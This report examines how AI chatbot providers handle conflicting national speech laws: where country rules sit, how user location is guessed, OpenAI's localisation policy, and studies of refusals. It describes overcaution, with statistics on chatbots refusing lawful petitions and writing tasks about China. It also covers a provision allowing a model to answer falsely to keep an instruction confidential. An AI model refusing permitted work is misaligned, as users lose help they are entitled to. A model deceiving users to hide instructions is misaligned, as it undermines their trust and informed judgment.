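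| United Kingdom, "coward" | American company | None | Same limit on jurisdiction; honest opinion is unsettled for a chatbot | Probably none | Same as for the bribery claim |

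## What choices does a provider have when national speech laws disagree?

A provider can follow the strictest law everywhere, follow its home country's law everywhere, vary its answers by country, leave the country, or set a minimum standard based on human rights and contest any order that falls below it. If it wants to obey the law and stay in the country, varying its answers usually withholds the fewest lawful answers from users. However, once a provider can vary its answers to comply with reasonable laws, it can easily comply with oppressive ones too.

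### Five responses to one order

Suppose Turkey forbids chatbots to call the fictional President Kaya a coward, while most other countries allow it.

The provider could stop its chatbot from using the word about Kaya anywhere. It would then need only one set of rules and tests, but users in Canada and elsewhere outside Turkey would lose a lawful answer because of a law they cannot vote on. This policy is fairly safe legally, because countries that protect an insult rarely require anyone to say it. The main risk is in the United States, where the FTC chairman wrote in his 2025 letter that a company might deceive consumers if it adopted a censorship policy because of a foreign government's actions and did not prominently disclose that reason.

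An American provider could instead follow American law everywhere. Turkish users would get answers their government forbids, but people abroad would lose protections their laws give them. A German whom the chatbot falsely called a criminal, for example, could no longer count on the provider to obey a German injunction. The provider would also risk fines, blocking orders and the prosecution of its local staff.

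If the provider varied its answers by country, only users in Turkey would get an answer without the word "coward". OpenAI has published a policy on this kind of localisation and has reportedly worked on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. The provider would still face some legal risk, because the software would mistake some users in Turkey for users abroad and a court might order worldwide removal.

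Following local rules can also cause trouble for providers in the United States. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed FTC policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. The FTC took public comments until the end of July 2026. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) criticises the proposal as political control presented as consumer protection. The proposal concerns American state laws, but the FTC could apply similar reasoning to any local rule that a provider hides from its users.

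Leaving Turkey would free the provider from most new orders and protect its staff. It would also deprive Turkish users of help unrelated to Kaya, such as with homework and tax forms. Local competitors would gain, including any that censor more. Google censored its search results to enter China, as Ball and Hackemann recall, but stopped in 2010 and sent users to its Hong Kong site. A provider that leaves may still face old claims, and new ones in courts that assert jurisdiction over foreign websites.

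Finally, the provider could obey orders that meet human rights standards and contest the others. It might remove a false claim that Kaya took bribes but go to court to keep the word "coward". Turkish users would gain if it won. If it lost, it would have legal fees to pay and might still be blocked. X took this approach when it challenged India's takedown portal in the Karnataka High Court, and it lost.

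### What is the human rights minimum?

The usual starting point is General Comment 34 (2011), in which the United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets the treaty right to freedom of expression. Under it, a country may restrict speech only through a law precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The law must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a government cannot use a harsh measure if a milder one would work.

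The government has to show what the threat is and prove a direct and immediate connection between the words and it. The Turkish order that blocked 50 of Grok's posts on national security grounds would probably fail this test. Besides laws against insulting leaders, the Committee objects to blanket bans on particular websites and to blasphemy laws that cover more than incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

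Defamation laws can meet the test if they include defences such as truth. The Committee asks countries to consider not penalising false statements about public figures that were published in error and without malice, which is much closer to the American rule than to the German one. But an injunction that only stops a false claim is much milder than damages or prison, so a provider would have little reason to contest the Munich order on these grounds.

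Holocaust denial is harder, because even a provider that applies a human rights minimum must choose between authorities. The UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights disagree about laws that ban denial. The European court allows governments some freedom to judge what their own country needs (a "margin of appreciation"), and the Committee rejects that approach. A provider that followed the Committee strictly might have to contest the French and German bans, unless it treated denial as incitement to hatred, while one that followed the European court would obey them.

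The treaty binds governments, so a company cannot escape a Turkish fine simply by citing it. Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* explains that members of this industry scheme, which have included Google and Microsoft, should obey applicable laws and respect human rights. Where the two conflict, they should honour human rights "to the greatest extent possible" and be able to demonstrate their efforts. For a chatbot provider, this could mean insisting on a written order, interpreting it narrowly, appealing, and telling users why an answer is missing.

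The initiative asks members to consider whether their presence in a country would make abuses easier or help to reduce them, but it does not tell them when to leave. It accepts that a government may block members for following its principles. Independent assessors review how members handle such cases, but the individual assessments are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a particular company fought a particular order.

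### Why providers withhold too much

Whichever policy a provider adopts, it has a reason to withhold more than the law requires. Lawyers call this collateral censorship, which Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, defines as a state targeting one party to control what another says. If a government threatened to fine Facebook for its users' posts, for example, Facebook would delete lawful posts too, because losing a few users would cost it much less than repeated fines.

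An author would be less cautious than a website facing the same fine. Wu (2011) points out in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that people write to build a reputation, warn others, take revenge or express themselves. The website gets none of these benefits, and its advertising revenue hardly changes if it removes one post. It also knows less than the author about whether an accusation is true and has less time to find out. A financial message board might therefore remove every allegation of corporate wrongdoing, including those from honest whistleblowers.

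Balkin and Wu both limit this argument to companies that carry other people's speech. Balkin sees no special problem when the company that faces the penalty also produces the speech, because the law assumes that a newspaper wants to defend what its reporters write. Wu likewise thinks that a company that acts as an original speaker should not get an intermediary's immunity. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its provider looks like the newspaper in Balkin's example.

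A chatbot provider can be held liable like an author, but its incentives are closer to a message board's. A newspaper that has spent months investigating a corrupt mayor badly wants to print the story. OpenAI has no such interest in whether ChatGPT tells someone in Lyon about the mayor. It may have to pay damages if the answer is false, but it loses almost nothing if ChatGPT declines to discuss him.

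This doesn't mean providers should have immunity, because that would leave the victims of invented accusations without a remedy. Wu suggests that when the law makes speakers too cautious, it is better to change the liability rule itself. Making providers liable only after a complaint would help, although Wu warns that companies may then remove whatever anyone complains about.

Collateral censorship in Balkin's original sense can occur when a user wants a chatbot's help to speak. A leaflet criticising the king of Thailand, for example, is still the user's own speech when the user asks a chatbot to translate it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, note that restrictions on chatbots affect ordinary tasks such as drafting and translating, which platform moderation never affected. They also argue that a broad refusal may be cheaper for a developer than a selective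 one. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives a possible example, in which Claude wrote a pamphlet criticising King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king.

Wu doubts that the threat of users switching to another provider can completely solve the problem of overcaution, because people often lack good alternatives and information. The lack of information is worse with chatbots because, as Liu and colleagues observe, outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal.

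### Ten countries and one ban

An invented example shows how much lawful speech is at stake. Users in each of ten countries send a chatbot one million queries a month on some topic. One country bans the answer and the other nine allow it. Location software wrongly places 2% of users in the banning country outside it, and 2% of users in the other nine countries inside it.

| Policy | Lawful answers lost per month | Unlawful answers given per month |
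|---|---|---|
| Answer everywhere | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Ban the answer everywhere | 9,000,000 | 0 |
| Ban it only in the one country | 180,000 | 20,000 |

The country rule blocks 2% of the nine million lawful answers and lets through 2% of the one million unlawful ones. Compared with the global ban, it allows 8.82 million more lawful answers and 20,000 more unlawful ones, or 441 lawful answers for each unlawful one. The real result would probably be better, since software that misplaces a user from one of the nine countries will often place them in another where the answer is lawful.

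Whether this is a good trade depends on what the banned answer says. Few people outside the government would give up 441 lawful answers to prevent one insult to a president, but more might do so to prevent a reply that urged readers to attack a particular mosque. Some of the 20,000 users would also be using a VPN to hide their location, and anyone who thinks the ban is unjust will be glad that they succeeded.

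### When a provider would choose a global ban

A provider also has to consider money. Suppose it earns a tenth of a cent from each lawful answer, and each unlawful answer carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $1,000 fine, for an expected penalty of ten cents. Maintaining the country rule costs $5,000 a month, mainly for lawyers and testing.

Answering everywhere would cost $100,000 a month in expected fines. A global ban would cost $9,000 in lost earnings. The provider would choose the country rule because it would cost the least, at $7,180 ($180 in lost earnings, $2,000 in expected fines and $5,000 in maintenance).

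If the government triples the fine to $3,000, expected fines under the country rule rise to $6,000 and the total cost rises to $11,180, making the global ban cheaper. The provider switches to the ban, and people in the nine other countries lose 8.82 million lawful answers a month. If the country rule cost only $500 a month to maintain, the total would be $6,680 and the provider would keep it even with the higher fine.

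The cost of a global ban also depends on how many people abroad ask about the topic. If the other nine countries sent only 10,000 queries each, the ban would cost the provider $90 a month, far less than maintaining any special rule. A provider is therefore more likely to apply a small country's ban worldwide if few outsiders ask about its ruler. A worldwide refusal to criticise the American president would annoy far more customers.

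The size of the banning country's market determines whether the provider stays. If the provider earns only $5,000 a month in profit there across all topics, leaving is cheaper than either the original country rule or the global ban. If it earns $1 million a month, it will accept heavy restrictions to stay. Large countries can therefore expect providers to comply, while small ones may lose the service.

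Ball and Hackemann worry that governments with large markets, mainly China, will set the rules for everyone because providers want to avoid the cost of tuning a model for each region. The invented figures only partly support this. A large market gives a provider a reason to obey the rule inside that country, but the provider needs a further reason, such as high fines or maintenance costs, to apply it elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann also note that Western models are not available in China, so for now American providers have little Chinese chatbot business to protect.

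These calculations leave out what an answer is worth to its reader. If each answer is worth one cent, the global ban costs readers in the nine countries $90,000 a month, ten times what the provider loses. Collateral censorship arises from this difference. The Laboratorium (2023), a legal scholar's blog, describes a more general economic model of how liability rules can lead to both too much and too little moderation.

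Real penalties are also less predictable than a fine per answer. A government might arrest an employee or block the whole service over a single reply. A provider that fears this may consider even 20,000 unlawful answers too many and choose the global ban, whatever the average cost.

### The case for country-specific answers

The best argument for applying each country's speech rules there is democratic. Germans elect the parliament that bans Holocaust denial and can elect another one to repeal the ban, but they have no vote over who manages a company in California. If the company gave every country the answers it gives Americans, it would override a decision German voters were entitled to make.

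Critics can reply that many speech laws come from governments that voters cannot easily remove, and that a ban on insulting the president makes removing them harder. This is a good reason to treat laws differently, but not to ignore all of them. A provider has more reason to defer to a law that opponents can campaign against and independent courts can strike down. The democratic argument is a much stronger reason to obey Germany's ban on Holocaust denial than Thailand's ban on insulting the king.

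International experts on free expression support local choice within limits. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which four international officials adopted in October 2025, calls for people to decide for themselves whether AI technologies fit their values and needs. It also warns that AI could make expression more uniform and erase cultural diversity. But the officials want any restriction to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and to leave room for political commentary and satire, so they would not support a law that protects a president from jokes.

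Another argument for country-specific settings comes from pluralistic alignment, research that tries to make models reflect the values of many different groups. Developers in a few American cities may misunderstand what counts as a grave insult in Indonesia, and an Indonesian setting could correct this. But people in the same country hold different values. A setting based on Turkish law would give a Kurdish student in Diyarbakır the same answers as a government minister, although the two may disagree on almost every political question. A provider can reduce this problem by applying country rules only to what the law forbids and presenting several views on everything else.

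Country rules also limit spillover, as the ten-country example shows, but this depends on where the provider puts the rule. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction inside the model goes with every copy, while one in the provider's own service affects only that service. A provider that wants to apply Turkish restrictions only in Turkey should therefore avoid training them into a model used worldwide.

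### The case against

The most obvious objection to complying is that it makes the provider complicit. If the provider hides criticism of a president who jails his opponents, it is helping him. The usual reply is that leaving would hurt users more, because they would lose everything else the chatbot offers and might turn to a local product that censors more. That reply is convincing when the chatbot openly declines a few questions, but much less so when the government wants it to deny a massacre, since users would be better off with no answer than with a false one.

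Country-specific rules can also give people conflicting answers about facts. A student in one country might read that the killing of Armenians from 1915 was genocide, while a student in another reads that it was not. Schoolbooks and newspapers already differ in this way, but a reader can see which newspaper they are holding, whereas a chatbot's user may assume that everyone gets the same answer. The provider could avoid the worst of this by withholding an answer instead of giving a false one, and by saying that local law is the reason. If a government forbade the explanation as well, the provider would have a much stronger reason to contest the order or leave the country.

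The most serious objection is that governments can easily extend the rules from law to propaganda. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods, which developers use to make models behave as intended, "dual-use". The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from mentioning a protest. Better methods therefore make more effective censorship possible. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek, similarly argues that different national rules can build regional ideological bias into models.

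Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They count a use as clear misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. A published ban on inciting violence could pass both tests, while a secret agreement to hide a minister's corruption would fail both.

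Governments can censor AI without alignment methods by banning a model, an objection that Ball and Hackemann discuss themselves. But a ban is much easier to notice than a chatbot's failure to mention a scandal. Ball and Hackemann also argue that constitutions and courts, which might be expected to prevent abuse at least in democracies, do so only where governments are willing and able to enforce the rules, including against foreign models. They want alignment research to continue, alongside independent audits, public tests for censorship and competition between models.

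A system of country settings makes each new government demand cheaper to meet, even though, as defenders of country rules can point out, every large provider can already make its model refuse things. In the ten-country example, cutting the cost of a rule from $5,000 to $500 protected people abroad from a global ban. The same saving would let a government add ten topics to its list for what one used to cost. A provider can make this harder by adding a topic only when it has a published law or a court order, appealing where it can, and publishing the list. It could then refuse an official who phones to ask for one more topic, because no law or order would support the request.

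## How can one model be made to answer differently in different countries?

A provider can train a country's rule into the model or put it in the software around the model. Rules in the software are cheaper, quicker to change and easier to confine to one country, but easier to get around. Either way, the provider usually has to guess where each user is, and it can't be certain that the chatbot will never repeat a claim a court has banned.

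### Six places to put a country rule

A country rule, or jurisdiction-specific setting, changes what a chatbot will say based on the country the user appears to be in. If the rule is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, every copy of the model includes it.

| Layer | What it changes | Cost | Rough time to revise | What the user notices | Goes with copied or open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
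| Training data | What the model learns | Very high | Months | Nothing | Yes |
| Post-training | Which answers the model tends to give or refuse | Moderate to high | Days or weeks | A refusal or a different answer, often unexplained | Yes, but others can train it away |
| System prompt | The instructions for each conversation | Almost none | Minutes | Usually nothing | No |
| Input and output filters | Which prompts reach the model and which replies reach the user | Low to moderate | Minutes for a word list, weeks for a new classifier | A refusal, a notice or a reply that disappears | No |
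| Search results | Which web pages the model can read | Low to moderate | Hours | Missing sources, which are hard to spot | No |
| Country settings of the product | Whether a service or feature is available | Low | Hours | A missing feature | No |

Engineers can delete pages from the training data before training begins. Ball and Hackemann explain that a list of keywords can remove a particular event, while a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) can remove a whole viewpoint. A model trained on no text about a massacre can't describe it unless it is given the facts later, for example through a web search. Filtering the training data is a poor way to apply one country's law, because the provider would need a separate model for that country.

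In post-training, the later tuning stage, developers can use human ratings or written guidelines, and guidelines are easier to revise. They could make a separate version for one country, or train a single model to follow a label such as "user in Thailand". The second option is cheaper to run but riskier, because a model trained to avoid discussing the Thai king when it sees that label might also avoid the subject when a Canadian asks in Thai.

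A provider can change a model's answers through its system prompt, without further training. For example, it can add a line telling the chatbot not to call the fictional President Kaya a coward when the user is in Turkey. But the model may misapply the line, or a user may get the model to ignore it. A small change can also have large side effects. Ball and Hackemann link Grok's praise of Hitler to the July 2025 changes in its system prompt.

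Filters are separate programs that check the prompt before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. Some act only after the reply has started to appear, so the user can see the filtering happen. Financial Times journalists, whom Ball and Hackemann cite, saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

Search filtering can make answers differ even if nobody has written a rule for the chatbot. If a search engine has removed an article about a man's old conviction from its results in the EU but not elsewhere, a chatbot that relies on those results could mention the conviction to a user in Chicago but not to one in Lyon.

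Country settings are the least precise layer. A provider might use them to turn off web search, public replies or the entire chatbot in one country. Users can at least see that something is missing, which they often can't with the other layers.

The last four layers disappear when someone runs the model on their own computers. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for teams to run on their own infrastructure (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A business that downloads one gets OpenAI's training but none of ChatGPT's filters. A rule in ChatGPT's system prompt would therefore not affect downloaded copies in Canada or Turkey.

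### Following one question from Izmir

Suppose Elif, who lives in Izmir, asks a chatbot, "Is President Kaya a coward?" A system using most of these layers would first work out which country's rules to apply.

Elif's request arrives with a network address. The provider can look up the address in a database that lists which internet companies use which addresses, and find that it is assigned to Turkey. The lookup takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require Elif to do anything, but a VPN would defeat it.

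The provider can also look at her account, which may include a country she chose when she signed up or a phone number with a Turkish prefix. That information might be years out of date. A payment card is harder to fake, but free users may not have given one. Her phone could report its precise location if she allowed it.

Language is the weakest clue to a user's country. If 20 million people wrote to the chatbot in Turkish each month and three million of them lived outside Turkey, a rule based on language would wrongly restrict those three million. It would also miss everyone in Turkey who writes in English or Kurdish.

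If clues about a user's location conflict, the provider must decide which to follow. Blocking orders usually concern what people can read inside a country, so the network address is normally the most relevant clue. A provider very worried about fines might instead apply Turkish rules whenever any clue points to Turkey. This would cover more users in Turkey who hide their location, but it would also restrict a student in Toronto who still has a Turkish phone number.

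After the software labels Elif's request as Turkish, an input filter checks her question. It should let the question through, because she is asking for an opinion and an answer could describe Kaya's record without insulting anyone. The software adds the Turkish rule to the system prompt, and the search tool leaves out pages that Turkey has ordered the provider to hide.

The model then writes a draft containing the sentence "Opponents called Kaya a coward for missing the debate." The output filter must classify this as an insult or a report of one. It could delete the sentence, have the model rewrite it or block the whole draft. Deleting the sentence would preserve the most useful information, as long as the rest of the answer still made sense.

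Finally, the chatbot shows Elif the answer with a notice that it has left out an opinion about a public official because of Turkish law. Giving this notice is easy if a filter removed the opinion, since the software has a record of what it did. It is much harder if the rule is in the model's training. A model that never learned about an event can't tell the user that something is missing, and one trained to avoid a subject may avoid it without mentioning the law. A provider that promises to disclose omissions therefore has a good reason to put its country rules in filters.

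### Where the location guess goes wrong

A German tourist in Istanbul counts as a user in Turkey under a Turkish blocking order, even if all the tourist's account details are German. The phone's IP address may also point to Germany, because mobile companies often route a roaming customer's data through the customer's home country. If the tourist switches to the hotel's wifi, the same phone will appear to be in Turkey.

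Saved conversations cause a related problem. The tourist might receive a rude answer about Kaya while in Berlin and reopen it in Istanbul. An output filter that checks only new replies would miss it. The provider could check old conversations whenever someone opened them abroad, but parts of users' own records would then disappear when they travelled.

Someone using a shared account may not be in the country where it is billed. A parent in Ankara might share a subscription billed in Turkey with a daughter studying in London. If the provider applied the billing country's rules to both, the daughter would get Turkish restrictions in Britain. Using the network address of each request would solve this, unless she connected through her parent's home network.

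Rules based on language or phone numbers are particularly likely to harm people in a diaspora. Many emigrants keep a number from their old country and write in its language, so the software would apply that country's rules to them, even though some left because of its government.

Providers have the most difficulty tailoring answers to a country when businesses use their models. Many businesses reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts and receive replies. If an airline runs its help desk on a server in Ireland, the model's provider sees an Irish IP address for every customer, including those in Ankara, unless the airline passes on their location.

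The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, says that legal limits may depend on where both the developer and the user are (OpenAI, 2025). It also says that in API use the model can't know whether there is a user separate from the developer. The model therefore can't apply the law of the user's country by itself.

A model provider could require an airline that runs a chatbot on its model to send a country code with every prompt, but the provider would then depend on the airline to get the code right. Or the provider could leave compliance with local law to the airline, which knows its customers better and chose to serve them. That division is sensible for an airline but works less well for a two-person company that sells a writing app in 100 countries and has no lawyers.

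### Why is it hard to obey a ban on one false claim?

In the Campact case, the Hamburg court prohibited xAI from claiming that taxes finance the association. A filter could block the sentence "Taxpayers finance Campact." But the model could also write that Campact lives off public money, or that it would close without grants from Berlin. It could include Campact in a list of state-funded groups, which is roughly what Grok originally did. If a user asked whether taxes fund Campact, the model could answer "Yes", which contains none of the words on the filter's list.

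A word filter also blocks true statements that contain all the words in the banned sentence, such as "It is false that taxpayers finance Campact." A crude filter would have blocked the correct denial heise online got from Grok after the injunction. Grok added that misinformation on the subject was circulating, but mentioned the injunction against xAI only when asked.

A better filter would use a second language model to judge whether the reply, read together with the user's question, states or implies that Campact depends on public money. That would catch the bare "Yes" and allow the denial. The provider could save money by running this check only when someone mentioned Campact anywhere in the conversation. But the second model would make mistakes too, especially with jokes, hints and quotations.

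Another method is to give the chatbot the right answer. xAI could add a line to Grok's instructions saying that private donations fund Campact, or make Grok look the association up before answering. This takes little effort and helps with paraphrases, because the model has a fact to work from instead of a phrase to avoid. However, someone has to keep the line up to date, since it would become misleading if Campact later accepted a government grant.

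Extra training might make the model repeat the false claim less often, but the provider would have to check that it had not made the model's answers about similar organisations worse. The fix might also not carry over to the next model, and OpenAI's release notes list at least six new or updated models between February and July 2026. A provider under an injunction should therefore keep a set of questions about the banned claim to test the model before every release.

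Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. Suppose the provider asks 1,000 varied questions about Campact and never gets the false claim. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But if 100,000 people then asked similar questions, a rate just under 0.3% would still produce almost 300 false answers. The provider also learns little about questions unlike the ones it asked.

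Still, if the claim reappeared, records of such tests could help the provider show a German court that it was not to blame. Having blocked a single sentence would be much weaker evidence.

Providers use filters to comply with court judgments and state requirements, which heise online describes as normal well beyond China. Some have been very crude. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood", the name of an Australian mayor it had wrongly accused. The filter reliably kept ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but it also kept it from accurately describing him as a whistleblower or helping anyone else with the same name.

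### What OpenAI allows a country to change

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on localisation, which means adapting a product to one country's language, law or norms. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company explains that most countries can't build the most advanced models themselves and that their governments want more than a translated product. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

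Some of the policy's limits apply wherever OpenAI's models run, including in government projects. They forbid using the models to help with persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people on a large scale, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation in these products may change the language or tone of an answer but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", and users must still be able to get safety-critical information.

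If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything the law requires it to add.

If a user in Turkey asked about the mass killing of Armenians from 1915, for example, ChatGPT could answer in Turkish and phrase the answer tactfully. But it could not tell Turkish users that historians reject the term genocide while telling French users that historians accept it. If Turkish law required ChatGPT to omit part of the answer, it could do so with a notice that something had been left out.

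Removing the evidence for one side is hard to reconcile with the promise about balance, because it changes the balance of what remains. The notice helps, since readers can see from it that the answer is incomplete and look elsewhere, but it can't make the answer balanced. In effect, the promise covers only the changes that no law requires.

OpenAI's Model Spec says localisation must never override any principle above the lowest level of the rulebook, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy repeats the rule without this exception. The difference would matter if a government ordered ChatGPT to state a falsehood. The policy forbids this, but the Model Spec's exception might seem to allow it.

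However, the Model Spec's section on local law also tells the model not to undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and to identify any added information. Read together, the two documents most naturally mean that ChatGPT may pass on a statement the government requires if it labels the statement as government-required, but may not present a falsehood as its own answer.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. According to the release notes, the December 2025 revision mainly concerned teenagers. The August 2026 revision also covered questions with false premises and how clearly a model describes its own limits. Neither announcement mentions localisation, though both refer to small changes they don't list.

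Another part of the October 2025 version could weaken the promises. The rule against avoiding controversial topics is at the lowest level, so localisation can override it even when no law is involved. OpenAI's example for that rule is a question about Tiananmen Square, which the model should answer fully. A higher-level rule gives some protection, because OpenAI writes in its comments on that rule that the model should not censor topics in ways that could shut viewpoints out of public life.

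The other concerns confidential instructions. The Model Spec lets a model give a false answer, as a last resort, to protect an instruction explicitly marked as confidential. In OpenAI's example, the instruction is only a ban on the word "delve". If OpenAI marked a country rule as confidential, the model would have conflicting duties to disclose and hide it. OpenAI can avoid this by never making such rules confidential.

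OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also says that the Model Spec describes only the model, while the product has other layers, such as monitoring and policy enforcement. A promise about system messages does not by itself cover a filter. The February policy is better on this point because its promise to disclose legal omissions applies to ChatGPT as a product, whichever layer removes the text.

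The biggest gap is that OpenAI does not require companies that use its API, or administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer promises, though it encourages them to. It reasons that users can always get a transparent answer from ChatGPT itself. That is true only where ChatGPT is available and the user suspects that something is missing.

### The version for the UAE government

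The gap matters because OpenAI was reportedly working on a special version of ChatGPT with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. The news site Semafor reported the project on the day OpenAI published its localisation policy. According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

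OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE version was for the country's government to use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One anonymous person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under discussion.

OpenAI planned to make this version through post-training because training a new model from scratch would cost too much. The restrictions would then be partly in the weights, so a filter could not easily record what the model had left out.

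People in the UAE would still have the global version of ChatGPT. Albergotti reports that it works much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, OpenAI planned to adapt the answers and tell users about the restriction. For example, if a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asked about gay rights might be told that the request violated local law.

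The global version would apply the law and disclose what it omits as a result, as the February policy promises. That promise covers only legal omissions, so it would not cover a political line in the other version. The Model Spec also gives organisations a lot of freedom to set a viewpoint. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. A government department could give a similar instruction about the monarchy.

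OpenAI would still have to apply its limits on manipulation and persecution. Those limits would easily allow a chatbot that helped civil servants write letters in a respectful tone, but should rule out one that falsely told the public that the government had no critics in prison. Much therefore depends on whether the tuned version is used only within government offices or also answers the public's questions.

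OpenAI does not appear to have announced the release of the tuned version, but its work with the UAE has grown in other ways. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. One covers a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The system runs in data centres inside the UAE, and officials make the final decisions.

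Under another of the agreements, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. A senior official quoted in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) says the partnership with Abu Dhabi's government began in early 2026, about when Semafor published its report. A school history lesson involves much more politics than a food import permit check, so the five-year agreement could test OpenAI's rules on facts and balance more severely than the permit system does.

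### Other providers

OpenAI's promises don't bind Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI or the French developer Mistral. These companies disclose different things about their systems, and not all of it would help a user find a country rule. In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, so anyone can check those for a country rule, but not Grok's training or filters. Anthropic publishes principles it uses to train Claude, so a reader can see what the company intends but not whether a particular reply left something out. Google has long published figures on how often governments ask it to remove content, but these don't show what a user of its Gemini chatbot is missing.

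Microsoft also lets companies that use models through its cloud adjust some of the content filters. Mistral has released the weights of many of its models, so a business that runs one itself can choose its own filters or use none. In both cases, a user who wants to know whether local law has changed an answer may have to ask the business that runs the chatbot, because the company that trained the model may not know.

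## Do chatbots already answer differently by country, and is law the cause?

Studies have found that chatbots answer differently depending on which company made them, which language the user writes in and which country the question is about. None of the studies described here tested whether answers depend on the user's location, which matters most for national speech laws. Law is probably a major cause of Chinese models' refusals to help with Chinese politics, but there is much less evidence that it explains the other differences.

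### What "by country" can mean

Suppose Mei, a student in Toronto, asks DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in English to help her organise a petition in Guangzhou. If it refuses, the reason could involve the developer's country, the language of the prompt, the subject or the user's location. To find out which factor matters, a researcher has to change one and keep the others the same.

Studies often change both the company and the language at once. If a study compares ChatGPT's answers in English with DeepSeek's in Chinese, either factor could explain the differences. A chatbot that is more cautious in Turkish than in English is also not necessarily obeying Turkish law, which applies to people in Turkey whatever language they use.

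### The same petition in Canada and in China

Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots' answers depend on the country a request is about by changing only the place names and the name of the government. They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about 18 policies, such as pension reform and rules for online speech. Half asked for help organising something peaceful and lawful, such as a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. Each request had a version set in China, one set in a democracy such as France or Canada, and one set in invented towns. They sent every version in English to ten models.

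| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a democracy | Refused when set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels instead when asked about Chinese cities.

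The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests for solo work. Even when the citizen supported the government, they refused 53.7% of organising requests and 23.6% of solo ones. Research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action. If the companies had wanted only to protect the government from criticism, it would be hard to explain why their models refused to help with rallies in its favour.

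The models went further than that pattern, however, and refused 42% of the requests for solo work critical of a government. They seemed able to tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four always complied and correctly labelled solo criticism 95% of the time.

The American models' results are harder to explain. They refused almost no requests except those about China, although their developers do not offer them there and so have little reason to follow Chinese law. The developers may worry that a user who organises a protest in China could go to prison, or the models may have learned to refuse these requests from Chinese text in their training data.

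It is less clear that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, which found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions more often than foreign ones do, especially on subjects that are sensitive in China. A model that is cautious about everything might also do this, so Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of similarly harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. Assigning the eight models to the two countries at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

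The experiment with place names is much stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. One limit is that AI systems did most of the coding, though two people checked a sample of 480 responses and largely agreed with the AI coding. Another is that the models will change. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know whether regulation caused the pattern.

### Answers that avoid the question

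When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This doesn't necessarily mean the models had become more helpful, because 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese dodged the task without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as unhelpful widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

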